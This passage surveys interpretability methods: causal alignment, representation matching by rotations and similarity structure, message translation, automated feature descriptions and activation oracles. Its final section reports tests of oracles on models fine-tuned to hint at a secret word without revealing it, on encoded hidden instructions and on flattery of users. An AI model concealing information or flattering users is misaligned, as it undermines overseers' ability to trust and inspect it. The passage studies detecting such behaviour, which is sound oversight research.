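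Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful axis can have a null part. In the three-neuron example, they remove the null part from the third neuron's axis, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the neuron that carries the signal.

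This counterexample works only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap with an axis of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), the changed activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. But the suspect axis (0.71, 0.71, 0) then passes too, because removing its null part leaves that same direction. The test can't distinguish the two axes when there is only one output, though it can in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

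Wu and colleagues also object that changing 4.2 per cent of answers counts as finding nothing, because GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. They cite accuracies of around 85 per cent from their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several parts of the model contribute to the answer, and three components that each have an effect of nearly 50 per cent could together reverse it.

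The dispute is partly about the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the three-neuron network can make their suspect axis the one that carries the signal and make the other two the disconnected and dormant pair. Calling one pathway real and the other dormant is therefore a convention in that network. In GPT-2, such a change of axes would have to mix activations from different components, so the distinction is less arbitrary. A low score after removing the null part is a good reason to distrust an axis, especially if swapping the whole component has no effect.

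### Maps that can align almost anything

DAS restricts R to rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of causal alignment, in which any learnable invertible function can replace R. One block of the transformed vector holds activity that has no effect on behaviour, and the other blocks hold the variables.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on this function, some map aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

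- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map can work like a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can identify which inputs a swapped vector came from and send it to an activation that produces the desired output. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

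Their experiments show that it is often learnable. For the task (w = x) = (y = z), rotations were much less accurate in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. A flexible nonlinear map was nearly perfect in all three layers, so where the variables seemed to be located depended on allowing only rotations. The most flexible map was also more than 80% accurate on networks with random weights.

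The experiments on the task with two names used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, and aligned the algorithm even with trained models too small to solve the task. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave almost perfect alignment throughout training. Alignment with rotations followed the model's performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

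This seems to favour rotations, and Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. The dilemma in the paper's title is that restricting the search to rotations could miss a concept the network stores nonlinearly, while lifting the restriction makes a perfect score uninformative.

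Testing on new data partly addresses this problem. The maps worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A map that had found the network's own variable for name order should not depend on particular names. Anyone reporting an alignment should therefore test it on new names or objects, run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network, and report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more flexible. A rotation that passes these tests is much better evidence than a nonlinear map with a perfect score on familiar examples.

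### Fixing the axes during training

Someone who can retrain the network can choose its axes in advance. Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin proposed for image classifiers in 2020, replaces a normalisation step with whitening followed by a learned rotation. The researcher assigns each chosen concept to an axis and supplies example images. If x̃ is a whitened activation vector and qⱼ is the axis for concept j, training adjusts the rotation to maximise

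Σⱼ (average of qⱼ·x̃ over the examples of concept j)

while the rest of the network learns its usual task. This settles the rotation and the permutation together for the chosen concepts, because axis 1 stands for "red" by design.

The method doesn't decode an existing network, since the retrained network may represent its inputs differently from the original. Like whitening, it also has trouble with correlated concepts, such as "dark" and "pumpkin". The score rewards an axis for responding to its concept but doesn't directly penalise responses to concepts nobody chose, so an axis assigned to "red" still needs testing on inputs that aren't red.

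### Finding concepts from behaviour

Probes, DAS and concept whitening all require someone to think of the concepts first. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, replace concept labels with groups of model behaviour. They look for concepts that have to change for the model's behaviour to move from one group to another.

In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones. For occupations in between, it is more likely to answer yes for men. The probability of "yes" therefore falls into four groups, which the concepts of occupation and gender explain. Changing only the gender can move a biography between the two middle groups, and changing only the occupation can move it from the highest group to a middle one.

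The method trains a small layer that converts the model's activations to a few coordinates z. Its first requirement is that weighted sums of these coordinates predict the behaviour group. This determines z up to an invertible linear map and a shift, much as output probabilities do for a last layer. The second requirement removes the mixing. For each pair of groups k and l, there should be some examples whose coordinates satisfy

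z_l = z_k + δ

where δ is nonzero in only one position. Rotating occupation and gender together would break this, since changing only the occupation would then change both coordinates. Goyal and colleagues prove that the two requirements recover the concepts up to order and scale, provided every concept is the only one that must change between some pair of groups.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated behaviour, so the true concepts were known. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the disentanglement score was 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.05 when the layer had to predict behaviour without the one-concept rule. For sparse autoencoders, the two features that best predicted behaviour scored at most 0.49, and using labels to choose the best feature for each concept raised this to 0.76. The new method had an advantage in this comparison, as Goyal and colleagues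 partly acknowledge, because sparse autoencoders don't train on the behaviour groups. The simulated behaviour was also designed to satisfy the one-concept rule.

Goyal and colleagues then studied when Llama refuses a request, using three groups of requests with a high, medium or low probability of refusal. In the two coordinates they obtained, harmful requests differed from seemingly harmful ones along one axis, and seemingly harmful requests differed from harmless ones along the other. They interpret the axes as harmfulness and topic. But they fixed the number of coordinates at two beforehand, and the training objective rewards differences that each lie along a single axis and together cover both axes. The result is therefore weak evidence that refusal depends on exactly two concepts, or that harmfulness and topic are the right names for them.

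## Matching an unknown representation to a known one

Someone who can interpret one network's representation can sometimes use it to interpret another's. If the two representations differ by a rotation, finding that rotation lets them convert the second network's activations into the first network's coordinates, where the existing feature directions, probes and names apply. This is easiest when both networks can process the same inputs. Otherwise, they have to compare the relations within each representation, and more than one match may fit.

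### Fitting a rotation to paired activations

Suppose both networks have d-dimensional representations and process the same n inputs. Put the known network's activation vectors in the columns of a matrix Y and the unknown network's in the columns of X, in the same order. Subtracting each network's average vector first removes any constant shift between the codes. A Procrustes fit is the rotation R that minimises

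‖RX − Y‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all inputs and coordinates. Expanding it gives

‖RX‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Tr(RXYᵀ)

Rotations preserve length, so ‖RX‖² = ‖X‖² and only the last term depends on R. The best rotation therefore maximises Tr(RXYᵀ). Let XYᵀ = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative. Moving Vᵀ to the front of the product doesn't change the trace, so

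Tr(RUΣVᵀ) = Tr(VᵀRUΣ) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀRU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which means that Z = I and

R = VUᵀ

In the two-neuron network, the rotated code stores the brick as (0.71, 0.71) and the tennis ball as (−0.71, 0.71), while the original stores them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we don't subtract the averages, Y is the identity and XYᵀ = X. Since X is itself a rotation, U = X and V = I, so R = Xᵀ, which rotates the code back by 45 degrees. R also sends the tomato, which wasn't used in the fit, from (0, 1.41) back to (1, 1). The fit also determines the order and signs of the axes, so we know which axis is "red" and which is "round".

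The singular values indicate how well the data determine R. If one is zero, the corresponding axis can be reversed without affecting the fit, and if several are zero, those axes can be rotated among themselves without affecting it. Once the averages have been subtracted, at least d + 1 inputs are needed for all the singular values to be nonzero. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so noise may determine the rotation of the weakest directions even in a large sample.

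If a hidden layer's only symmetries are reordering and rescaling its neurons, R should be a permutation. The decoder can correlate every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other over the same inputs, then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair them. Positive rescaling doesn't change correlations, so the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron doesn't affect the pairing.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between training runs

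McCann applied Procrustes fits to nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann used a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy to reconstruct the activations of another, first directly and then after a rotation fitted to a single batch of text. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average vector.

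| Measure | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average firing correlation | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Entries with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The ranges cover different positions in the network. Before the rotation, explained variance was negative at every position from the third block onwards, as happens when the output is unrelated to the input. The error is then the sum of the input's variance and the output's variance, so an output with the same variance as the input scores −1.

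The recovery to between 0.85 and 0.99 is weak evidence that the two networks share features. McCann also trained a small transformer on bracket matching, where the rotated activations scored 0.976 to 0.990, but random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct vectors well if they vary by the right amounts in the right directions, whatever concepts they contain. A rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance might achieve most of the recovery.

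Firing correlations are more informative. McCann used the first network's autoencoder to encode both networks' activations on the same text, then correlated each entry's activations across tokens. The correlations rose from almost nothing to 0.25–0.44, which is evidence of shared structure because it depends on individual entries responding to the same tokens. But correlations of this size also mean that a typical entry still activates on rather different text in the two networks. A decoder should transfer a label such as "legal citations" only if that entry's own correlation is high.

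Matching activations also doesn't imply matching mechanisms. In the bracket-matching models, McCann aligned the weights as closely as possible and used one network to predict how much each of ten components mattered in another. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69.

The preprint recommends rotating steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change behaviour, before using them in another network, but its experiments cover only unrotated vectors. On Pythia, these changed the other network's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the output of the network they came from. *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann's post about the work, lists the benefit of rotating them among its untested predictions. McCann is the preprint's only author, and its experiments include no model larger than 71 million parameters, so the fit needs testing again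 on any larger model.

### Whether the rotations are uniformly random

McCann also claims that the rotation between two runs is statistically indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly from all possible rotations. This would mean that the first network's axes give no information about the second's. McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim more than the others.

The preprint's first piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity, which averaged 31.99 over 56 fits. A uniformly random rotation of 512 dimensions should be about √(2 × 512) = 32 away. But this distance depends only on the sum of R's diagonal entries, since

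‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2Tr(R)

A random permutation of the coordinates leaves one of them in place on average, so it is also about 32 from the identity. The second piece of evidence is that R's eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation (p ≈ 1.000). However, shifting every coordinate one place and moving the last to the front also gives evenly spread eigenvalues, so this highly regular permutation would pass both tests. McCann rules out a plain permutation separately, because the nearest one is 29.6 from R. Other structured rotations remain possible, especially if only the few high-variance directions are structured and noise determines the rest.

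The preprint's autoencoders provide a stronger test. If the rotation is uniformly random, the feature directions of two networks should be unrelated until someone applies R. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 512 dimensions is typically about 1/√512 = 0.044 in magnitude. A dictionary with eight entries per dimension has 4,096 directions, and the best match among that many random directions should have a cosine of about 3.6 × 0.044 = 0.16. McCann reports average best matches of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation.

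McCann explains this by saying that the decoder columns align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder's encoder and decoder work in the same space. The decoder has to output vectors in the second network's code, so if that code is a rotated version of the first, columns that follow the features have to rotate too.

The matches could arise if both autoencoders began training with the same random columns. A dictionary with eight times as many columns as dimensions can reconstruct activations fairly well without moving its columns far, so each column would still resemble its counterpart in the other dictionary, even if the two networks had nothing in common. If training turned each column by about 17 degrees, in unrelated directions in the two dictionaries, its cosine with the starting column would be about 0.956 and its cosine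 with its counterpart would be about 0.956² ≈ 0.91.

Other evidence makes this plausible. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia autoencoders on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for theirs. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They concluded that another group's success in matching features between layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed. Paulo and Belrose's own autoencoders started from different seeds and shared fewer than half of their entries, although they used a stricter criterion and a less stable design than McCann's.

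McCann's preprint doesn't report how the autoencoders were initialised, so shared initialisation is a guess. Retraining them from the public code with different seeds would test it. If the guess and the random-rotation claim are both right, the cosines of the unrotated matches should fall to about 0.16. If they stay near 0.9, the networks share directions and the rotation between them isn't random. Rotating the columns by R before comparing them would then test whether the features agree. Any comparison between dictionaries needs a check for shared initialisation, since a high cosine between two trained columns is weak evidence of agreement if they were identical before training.

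### When a rotation is too strict

A Procrustes fit requires both representations to have the same number of dimensions, and it can't stretch an axis. An affine map, which sends x to Ax + c, has neither limit. With the averages subtracted, the least-squares solution is

A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

McCann reports that Alan Chen, Jack Merullo, Ellie Pavlick and Alessandro Stolfo (2025) learned affine maps between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. They used the maps to transfer the weights of sparse autoencoders, and found that starting from a small model's autoencoder saved substantial computation when training one for a large model. Because the transferred weights were trained further, this result doesn't require the small model's features to fit the large model exactly.

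McCann argues that between runs of the same architecture, the best map is "not merely affine but *orthogonal*". The experiments can't establish this because McCann fitted only rotations, which are always orthogonal. The best linear map left a somewhat smaller error than the best rigid fit in the comparison of two Pythia-160M runs described under "What training determines about a representation".

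The extra freedom of an affine map has drawbacks. In 512 dimensions, the map has 262,656 adjustable numbers, about twice as many as a rotation has angles, and it can amplify directions that contain mostly noise. Feature directions and probe weights also no longer transform in the same way. A probe with weights w for the known network becomes one with weights Aᵀw for the unknown network, but transferring a feature direction requires a map from the known network to the unknown one, which the decoder may have to fit separately. Fitting both a rotation and an affine map, then comparing them on new inputs, shows whether the extra freedom helps.

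### Identifying neurons by their mutual similarities

Paired inputs may be unavailable, for example when a decoder has only the unknown network's weights, or activations recorded on texts that nobody kept. Rotation still preserves the angles and distances between the unknown vectors, since (RX)ᵀ(RX) = XᵀX. If the angles and distances between concepts are similar in both networks, a decoder can use them to match the concepts, and a Procrustes fit on the matched items then gives the rotation.

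Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried the matching step on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The background question was philosophical: whether the relations inside a system can fix what its states represent, with no outside interpreter. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit, and each neuron had a vector of 50 incoming weights. Shuffling the neurons hid which digit each one stood for. The procedure for identifying them was:

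1. Compute the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of every pair of output neurons, which gives a 10 × 10 matrix G.
2. Average these matrices over five reference networks whose digits are known, which gives G_ref.
3. For each of the 3,628,800 orderings P of the shuffled neurons, compute ‖G_ref − PGPᵀ‖.
4. Choose the ordering with the smallest distance and read off the digits.

The procedure identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden neurons during training. It identified 38 per cent in networks trained without dropout and 12 per cent in untrained ones, where chance is 10 per cent. All the trained networks classified digits about equally well, so a network's accuracy didn't indicate how easy it was to decode. The correct ordering was much closer to the reference than any other in networks trained with dropout, whereas many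 wrong orderings were almost as close in those trained without it.

The perfect score comes from only ten test networks, but the method also worked well when the reference and test networks had different hidden layers. A second decoder, a small transformer trained on 800 networks, was less accurate, at about 75 per cent for dropout networks and 25 per cent for the others. Its accuracy fell substantially when Lässig gave it only the target neuron's own similarities, so the relations among the other neurons also help to identify the target.

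Dropout doesn't make every relation clearer. Lässig also shuffled the 784 input neurons, one per pixel, and trained a decoder to predict each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. The decoder explained 84 per cent of the variance for standard networks and 70 per cent for dropout networks. Turning or mirroring an image leaves these distances unchanged, so predicting them doesn't require knowing the image's orientation.

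The method also relies on a closed list of ten digits and on references trained for the same task. No such list exists for hidden neurons, and two networks may not have the same set of hidden concepts.

### Why symmetry defeats matching

When Lässig used only two of the ten neurons, accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent. Two neurons have only one similarity between them, and swapping them does not change it. No amount of data helps, because a more precise measurement of that similarity still fits both orderings equally well.

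In general, matching can't distinguish two orderings if a permutation that turns one into the other leaves every relation unchanged:

PGPᵀ = G

Three concepts that are all equally similar can be matched to three points in any of six ways. Seven concepts evenly spaced on a circle can be matched in 14 ways, because the sequence can start at any point and run in either direction. Someone who found such a circle for the days of the week could tell which points are consecutive days, but not which point is Monday or which direction the week runs. In a real network the spacing is rarely even. If Saturday and Sunday lie unusually close together, only two of the 14 matchings remain, each the mirror image of the other. A second irregularity, such as a wide gap between Monday and Tuesday, can rule out one of them.

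Correlations can't identify the axes after whitening or ICA, because both methods make the recovered coordinates uncorrelated. The correlation matrix is then the identity, which is unchanged by every permutation P (PIPᵀ = I). The decoder has to use another property that differs between concepts, such as how often each is active, how asymmetric its distribution is, or which three concepts tend to occur together.

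Near-symmetries cause the same problem in noisy data. Before trusting a match, the decoder should list the orderings that fit almost as well as the best one. If "red" has the same position in all of them but "square" and "cube" trade places in some, only the name "red" is reliable.

### How much evidence a permutation needs

Breaking a substitution cipher is a well-studied version of the permutation problem. The cipher replaces each letter with another throughout a text, just as shuffling a layer moves each concept to another neuron. There are 26! possible keys, so identifying one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits of information.

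In 1949, Claude Shannon worked out how much text supplies that information. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy. A wrong key usually produces gibberish, and each extra letter lowers the chance that its output passes for English by a factor of about 2^3.2, or 9. After n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still give plausible English is roughly

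2^(88 − 3.2n)

That is about 17 million keys for 20 letters, and the number falls below one at 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. The count is rough because a short text doesn't contain every letter, and keys that differ only in the missing letters decode it identically.

Recent experiments fit the estimate. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer to solve these ciphers. On texts shorter than about 30 characters, it often made at least five errors. At about 75 characters, over 90 per cent of its solutions had at most one error, and from about 150 characters, about 95 per cent were perfect. The comparison with 28 letters is only approximate, because the texts kept their spaces and punctuation, which count towards the length but also reveal where words begin and end.

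Shen and Smith also found that the transformer could solve unseen ciphers after training on about 1,500 keys. Its early layers relied more on letter frequencies and its later layers on whole words. A decoder of neural codes can work in the same order, first comparing how often each neuron is active and then how neurons behave together.

The same calculation gives the information needed to name the neurons of a layer from their similarities.

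| Neurons | Bits needed to fix the order | Pairwise similarities | Bits needed per similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22 | 45 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 525 | 4,950 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 8,529 | 499,500 | 0.02 |

The number of similarities grows faster than the number of bits, so each similarity has to contribute less in a larger layer. This fits Lässig's result that accuracy relative to chance rose steadily from two neurons to ten. However, the similarities carry overlapping information, so these figures are minimums.

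Shannon's argument also assumes that the hidden text is in English. For networks, the corresponding assumption is that the unknown network has the same concepts as the known one, with similar statistics. If it doesn't, the best permutation may look convincing and still be wrong.

### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

A thousand neurons may have enough similarities to fix their order, but nobody can try all 1,000! orderings. Gromov-Wasserstein matching makes the search more manageable by allowing partial matches. Let Cᵢⱼ be the distance between items i and j in the known representation, and C′ₖₗ the distance between items k and l in the unknown one. The method looks for a table T, where Tᵢₖ is the amount of item i matched to item k, that minimises

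Σ (Cᵢⱼ − C′ₖₗ)² TᵢₖTⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. Every item has a fixed total weight to distribute. The sum is small if items that are close together in one representation have partners that are close together in the other.

Suppose the known network puts "cat" and "dog" at distance 1, "dog" and "car" at 2, and "cat" and "car" at 2.5. The unknown network has three unnamed points, with points 1 and 2 at distance 2.5, points 2 and 3 at 1, and points 1 and 3 at 2. Matching point 1 to "car", point 2 to "cat" and point 3 to "dog" makes every distance agree, so the score is 0. Matching points 1, 2 and 3 to "cat", "dog" and "car" instead gives distance errors of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

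The two representations can have different numbers of dimensions, and even different numbers of items, because the method never compares a vector in one with a vector in the other. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola used it to match word vectors from different languages without a dictionary. Even with partial matches, the search can stop at a poor local solution, so it is worth repeating from several starting points, and symmetric relations still produce several equally good answers.

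### Translating embeddings without pairs

In 2025, Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings (the vectors that search systems use to represent passages) from one model's embedding space to another's. It needs a collection of vectors from each model, but the collections can come from different texts.

Jha and colleagues used small networks to convert embeddings from two models into a shared space and then into either model's embedding space. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings, that return to the starting vector after a round trip, and that preserve the similarities between passages. They reported that translated vectors were close to the true ones for models with different architectures and training data. They were concerned about security, because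 someone who obtained only a database of embeddings could translate them into the embedding space of a familiar model and infer what the documents were about.

Symmetry limits this approach too. If a rotation leaves the cloud of target vectors unchanged, a translator that adds this rotation still produces realistic embeddings with the right similarities. The round trip doesn't expose the error, because the return translation can undo the rotation. The method can work only if the cloud is irregular enough to have a single good fit. Embeddings of varied real text may well be that irregular. Anyone who relies on such a translation should hold back a few known pairs to test it.

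### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Vectors can also be matched by the situations in which they occur. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied pairs of networks that learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars had to cross a map without colliding, although neither could see the other. Human players of the same game sent messages in English. No vectors were paired with English messages. People and networks might also use different strategies, so messages sent in the same situation need not have the same meaning.

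Andreas and colleagues define two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message z and a situation x, Bayes' rule gives

p(x|z) = p(z|x)p(x) / p(z)

The translation of a network's message is the English message that would give a listener the beliefs closest to those the network's message gives. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs, averaged over what the listener can already see.

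A simpler method is to translate a vector as the phrase people use most often in the same situations. Suppose a network sends a certain vector only when the target is red, and red and blue targets are equally common. People say "that one" for 70 per cent of targets of each colour, and "red" for the other 30 per cent of red targets. The simpler method translates the vector as "that one". Matching beliefs gives "red", because both "red" and the vector make the listener certain of the colour, while "that one" leaves red and blue equally likely.

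Another option is to choose translations that lead the listener to act correctly, but these can spread false beliefs. Andreas and colleagues imagine a listener who has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones, and whose only words for numbers of sides are "few" and "many". Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but misdescribes the shape. They chose to match beliefs because they wanted to understand the networks.

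Accurate beliefs still protect performance to some extent. For a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, where D is the divergence between the beliefs that the two messages produce. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, but if D is 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible loss. The paper also proves that the method finds the right strategy among several human ones if one of them matches the network's exactly and the strategies share no messages. For example, if some players report absolute positions and others relative ones, the method can still translate using the rarer strategy when it matches the network's.

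In the driving game, listeners had to guess which of two situations a message came from. A simple model fitted to recorded games stood in for the human listener, and it agreed with real people's judgements 77 per cent of the time.

| Translation method | Network to human listener | Human to network listener |
|---|---|---|
| Random message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most likely message | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Matching beliefs | 0.57 | 0.61 |
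| No translation, both sides use one language | 0.77 (human) | 0.85 (network) |

Matching beliefs was the only method to beat chance, but it lost most of the information. It performed better in simpler games about naming colours and birds.

This criterion does not use the geometry of the message vectors. Rotating or permuting the code leaves p(x|z) unchanged for every message, so the translations stay the same, and "red" and "blue" remain distinct even if their relations to other messages are identical. Translation requires knowing the situations in which the network produces each vector and how people would describe those situations. Andreas and colleagues suggest extending the idea to any network with an encoder and a decoder by treating the encoding as a message about the input.

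Direct training on labelled messages doesn't guarantee a good translation either. In *Neural Babel*, a blog post about a similar game, one network sent another a 12-number vector describing which of five objects to select. The pair succeeded over 99 per cent of the time. A translator trained on over a million vectors labelled with the underlying rule, such as "red and circle", reproduced the whole rule in only 38 per cent of new cases. Part of the shortfall arose because the translator chose each word separately and often produced nonsense. The labels also contributed, since different rules can select the same objects and the vector only has to convey the selection. Counting any rule that selected the right objects raised the score to 43 per cent, or 71 per cent among the well-formed translations.

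## Putting recovered features into words

Matching requires a representation that someone has already interpreted. Without one, researchers have to describe each recovered feature from scratch. A large dictionary contains far more features than people can inspect, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions and other language models to check them.

### Describing a feature from its strongest inputs

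Most automated descriptions follow a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Select the passages with the highest activations and mark each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
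4. Give a second model the description and some new passages without their activations, and ask it to predict the activations.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

Step 4 takes less work if it involves judging only whether the feature is active in each passage. The procedure uses a feature's activations but not its direction, so rotating the code doesn't affect the description as long as the decoder also rotates the feature's reading weights.

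The score depends heavily on the passages in step 4. The table shows an invented feature that responds to people in charge, and most strongly to monarchs.

| Passages about | Number of passages | Actual activation | Prediction from "monarchs" | Prediction from "people in charge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Captains, managers and head chefs | 90 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Anything else | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

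A model given only the strongest examples will probably describe the feature as "monarchs". If the test compares passages about monarchs with passages that mention nobody in charge, both "monarchs" and "people in charge" score 1. Over all 1,000 passages, "monarchs" scores 0.64 and "people in charge" scores 0.92, because "monarchs" misses 90 of the 100 passages that activate the feature. "Monarchs" correctly predicts whether the feature is active in 91 per cent of passages, but always answering "inactive" would be correct in 90 per cent.

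The examples in step 3 and the test passages should therefore cover the whole range of activations. The test should also include passages that fit the wording of a description but not its meaning, such as one about monarch butterflies, because random text rarely contains them.

### Describing a feature from its effects

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly show when it is active, but not how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that steering a model requires descriptions based on outputs. These can be obtained by amplifying the feature and recording which words become more probable, or by multiplying its direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word.

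Suppose a feature is active on "not only" and makes "but also" more probable. Neither phrase describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it prepares the second half of a construction. The paper found that output-based descriptions were often more abstract than input-based ones. In its tests, descriptions that combined the two kinds were best at predicting both a feature's activations and its effects.

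In a sparse autoencoder, a description of what activates a feature depends on the feature's encoder weights, while a description of how the feature affects the model's output depends on its decoder column, so both may be correct even if they disagree.

### Training a model to read activations

Another approach is to train a language model to turn whole activation vectors into text. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They converted the 1,568 activations of its first layer into letters representing five levels of strength, then fine-tuned a language model to turn the letters into lists of shapes. The training descriptions used only seven shapes, such as "corner" and "ellipse", so the model could not learn to report any others.

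LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, lets people ask questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Its training data consist of conversations in which an assistant is instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. A decoder receives activations from these conversations and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

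Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

where v is the vector to interpret. Dividing by ‖v‖ removes its length, so the oracle can't distinguish a strong activation from a weak one in the same direction.

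The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. The first was the LatentQA data, and the second was yes/no questions based on seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, a task that requires no labels.

### Testing decoders on facts outside the text

An oracle might answer a question by reconstructing the text near the activations and reasoning from that text, which researchers call text inversion. The answers can be correct, but they reveal little that someone couldn't learn by reading the text.

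Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on facts that fine-tuning had put into a model's weights. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to give details such as a person's favourite food from activations on "My name is Maria Silva". A third test used instructions that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned copies.

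| Test | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4%, best earlier method using activations |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52%, best earlier method using activations |
| Fictional people, open models | About 14% | About 5%, decoder without training |

On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle correctly answered 35 per cent of the questions about fictional people. These results are good evidence that oracles can extract some information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers about secret words and fictional people were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess without expressing uncertainty.

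*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested released oracles on three tasks where text inversion can't help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three. Asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, an oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The paper also found that an oracle can answer from its own knowledge. For example, an oracle asked about the profession of someone called Marie Curie could answer "physicist" without using the activations. The paper recommends repeating every question without activations to show how much they contribute.

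Part of the poor performance may come from how researchers scored the answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles answer "no" to almost every yes/no question. On a test for flattery of the user, the oracle's accuracy was only 0.50. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was the right answer, and a measure based on that ranking was 0.83. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

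Bauer and colleagues also wrote better training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the model's activations on it. Together with three other changes, these questions raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still often invented details.

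Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This raised precision from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left only 19.4 per cent of the items. Agreement is weaker evidence when the oracle could be answering from its own knowledge, because it may then give the same wrong answer each time.

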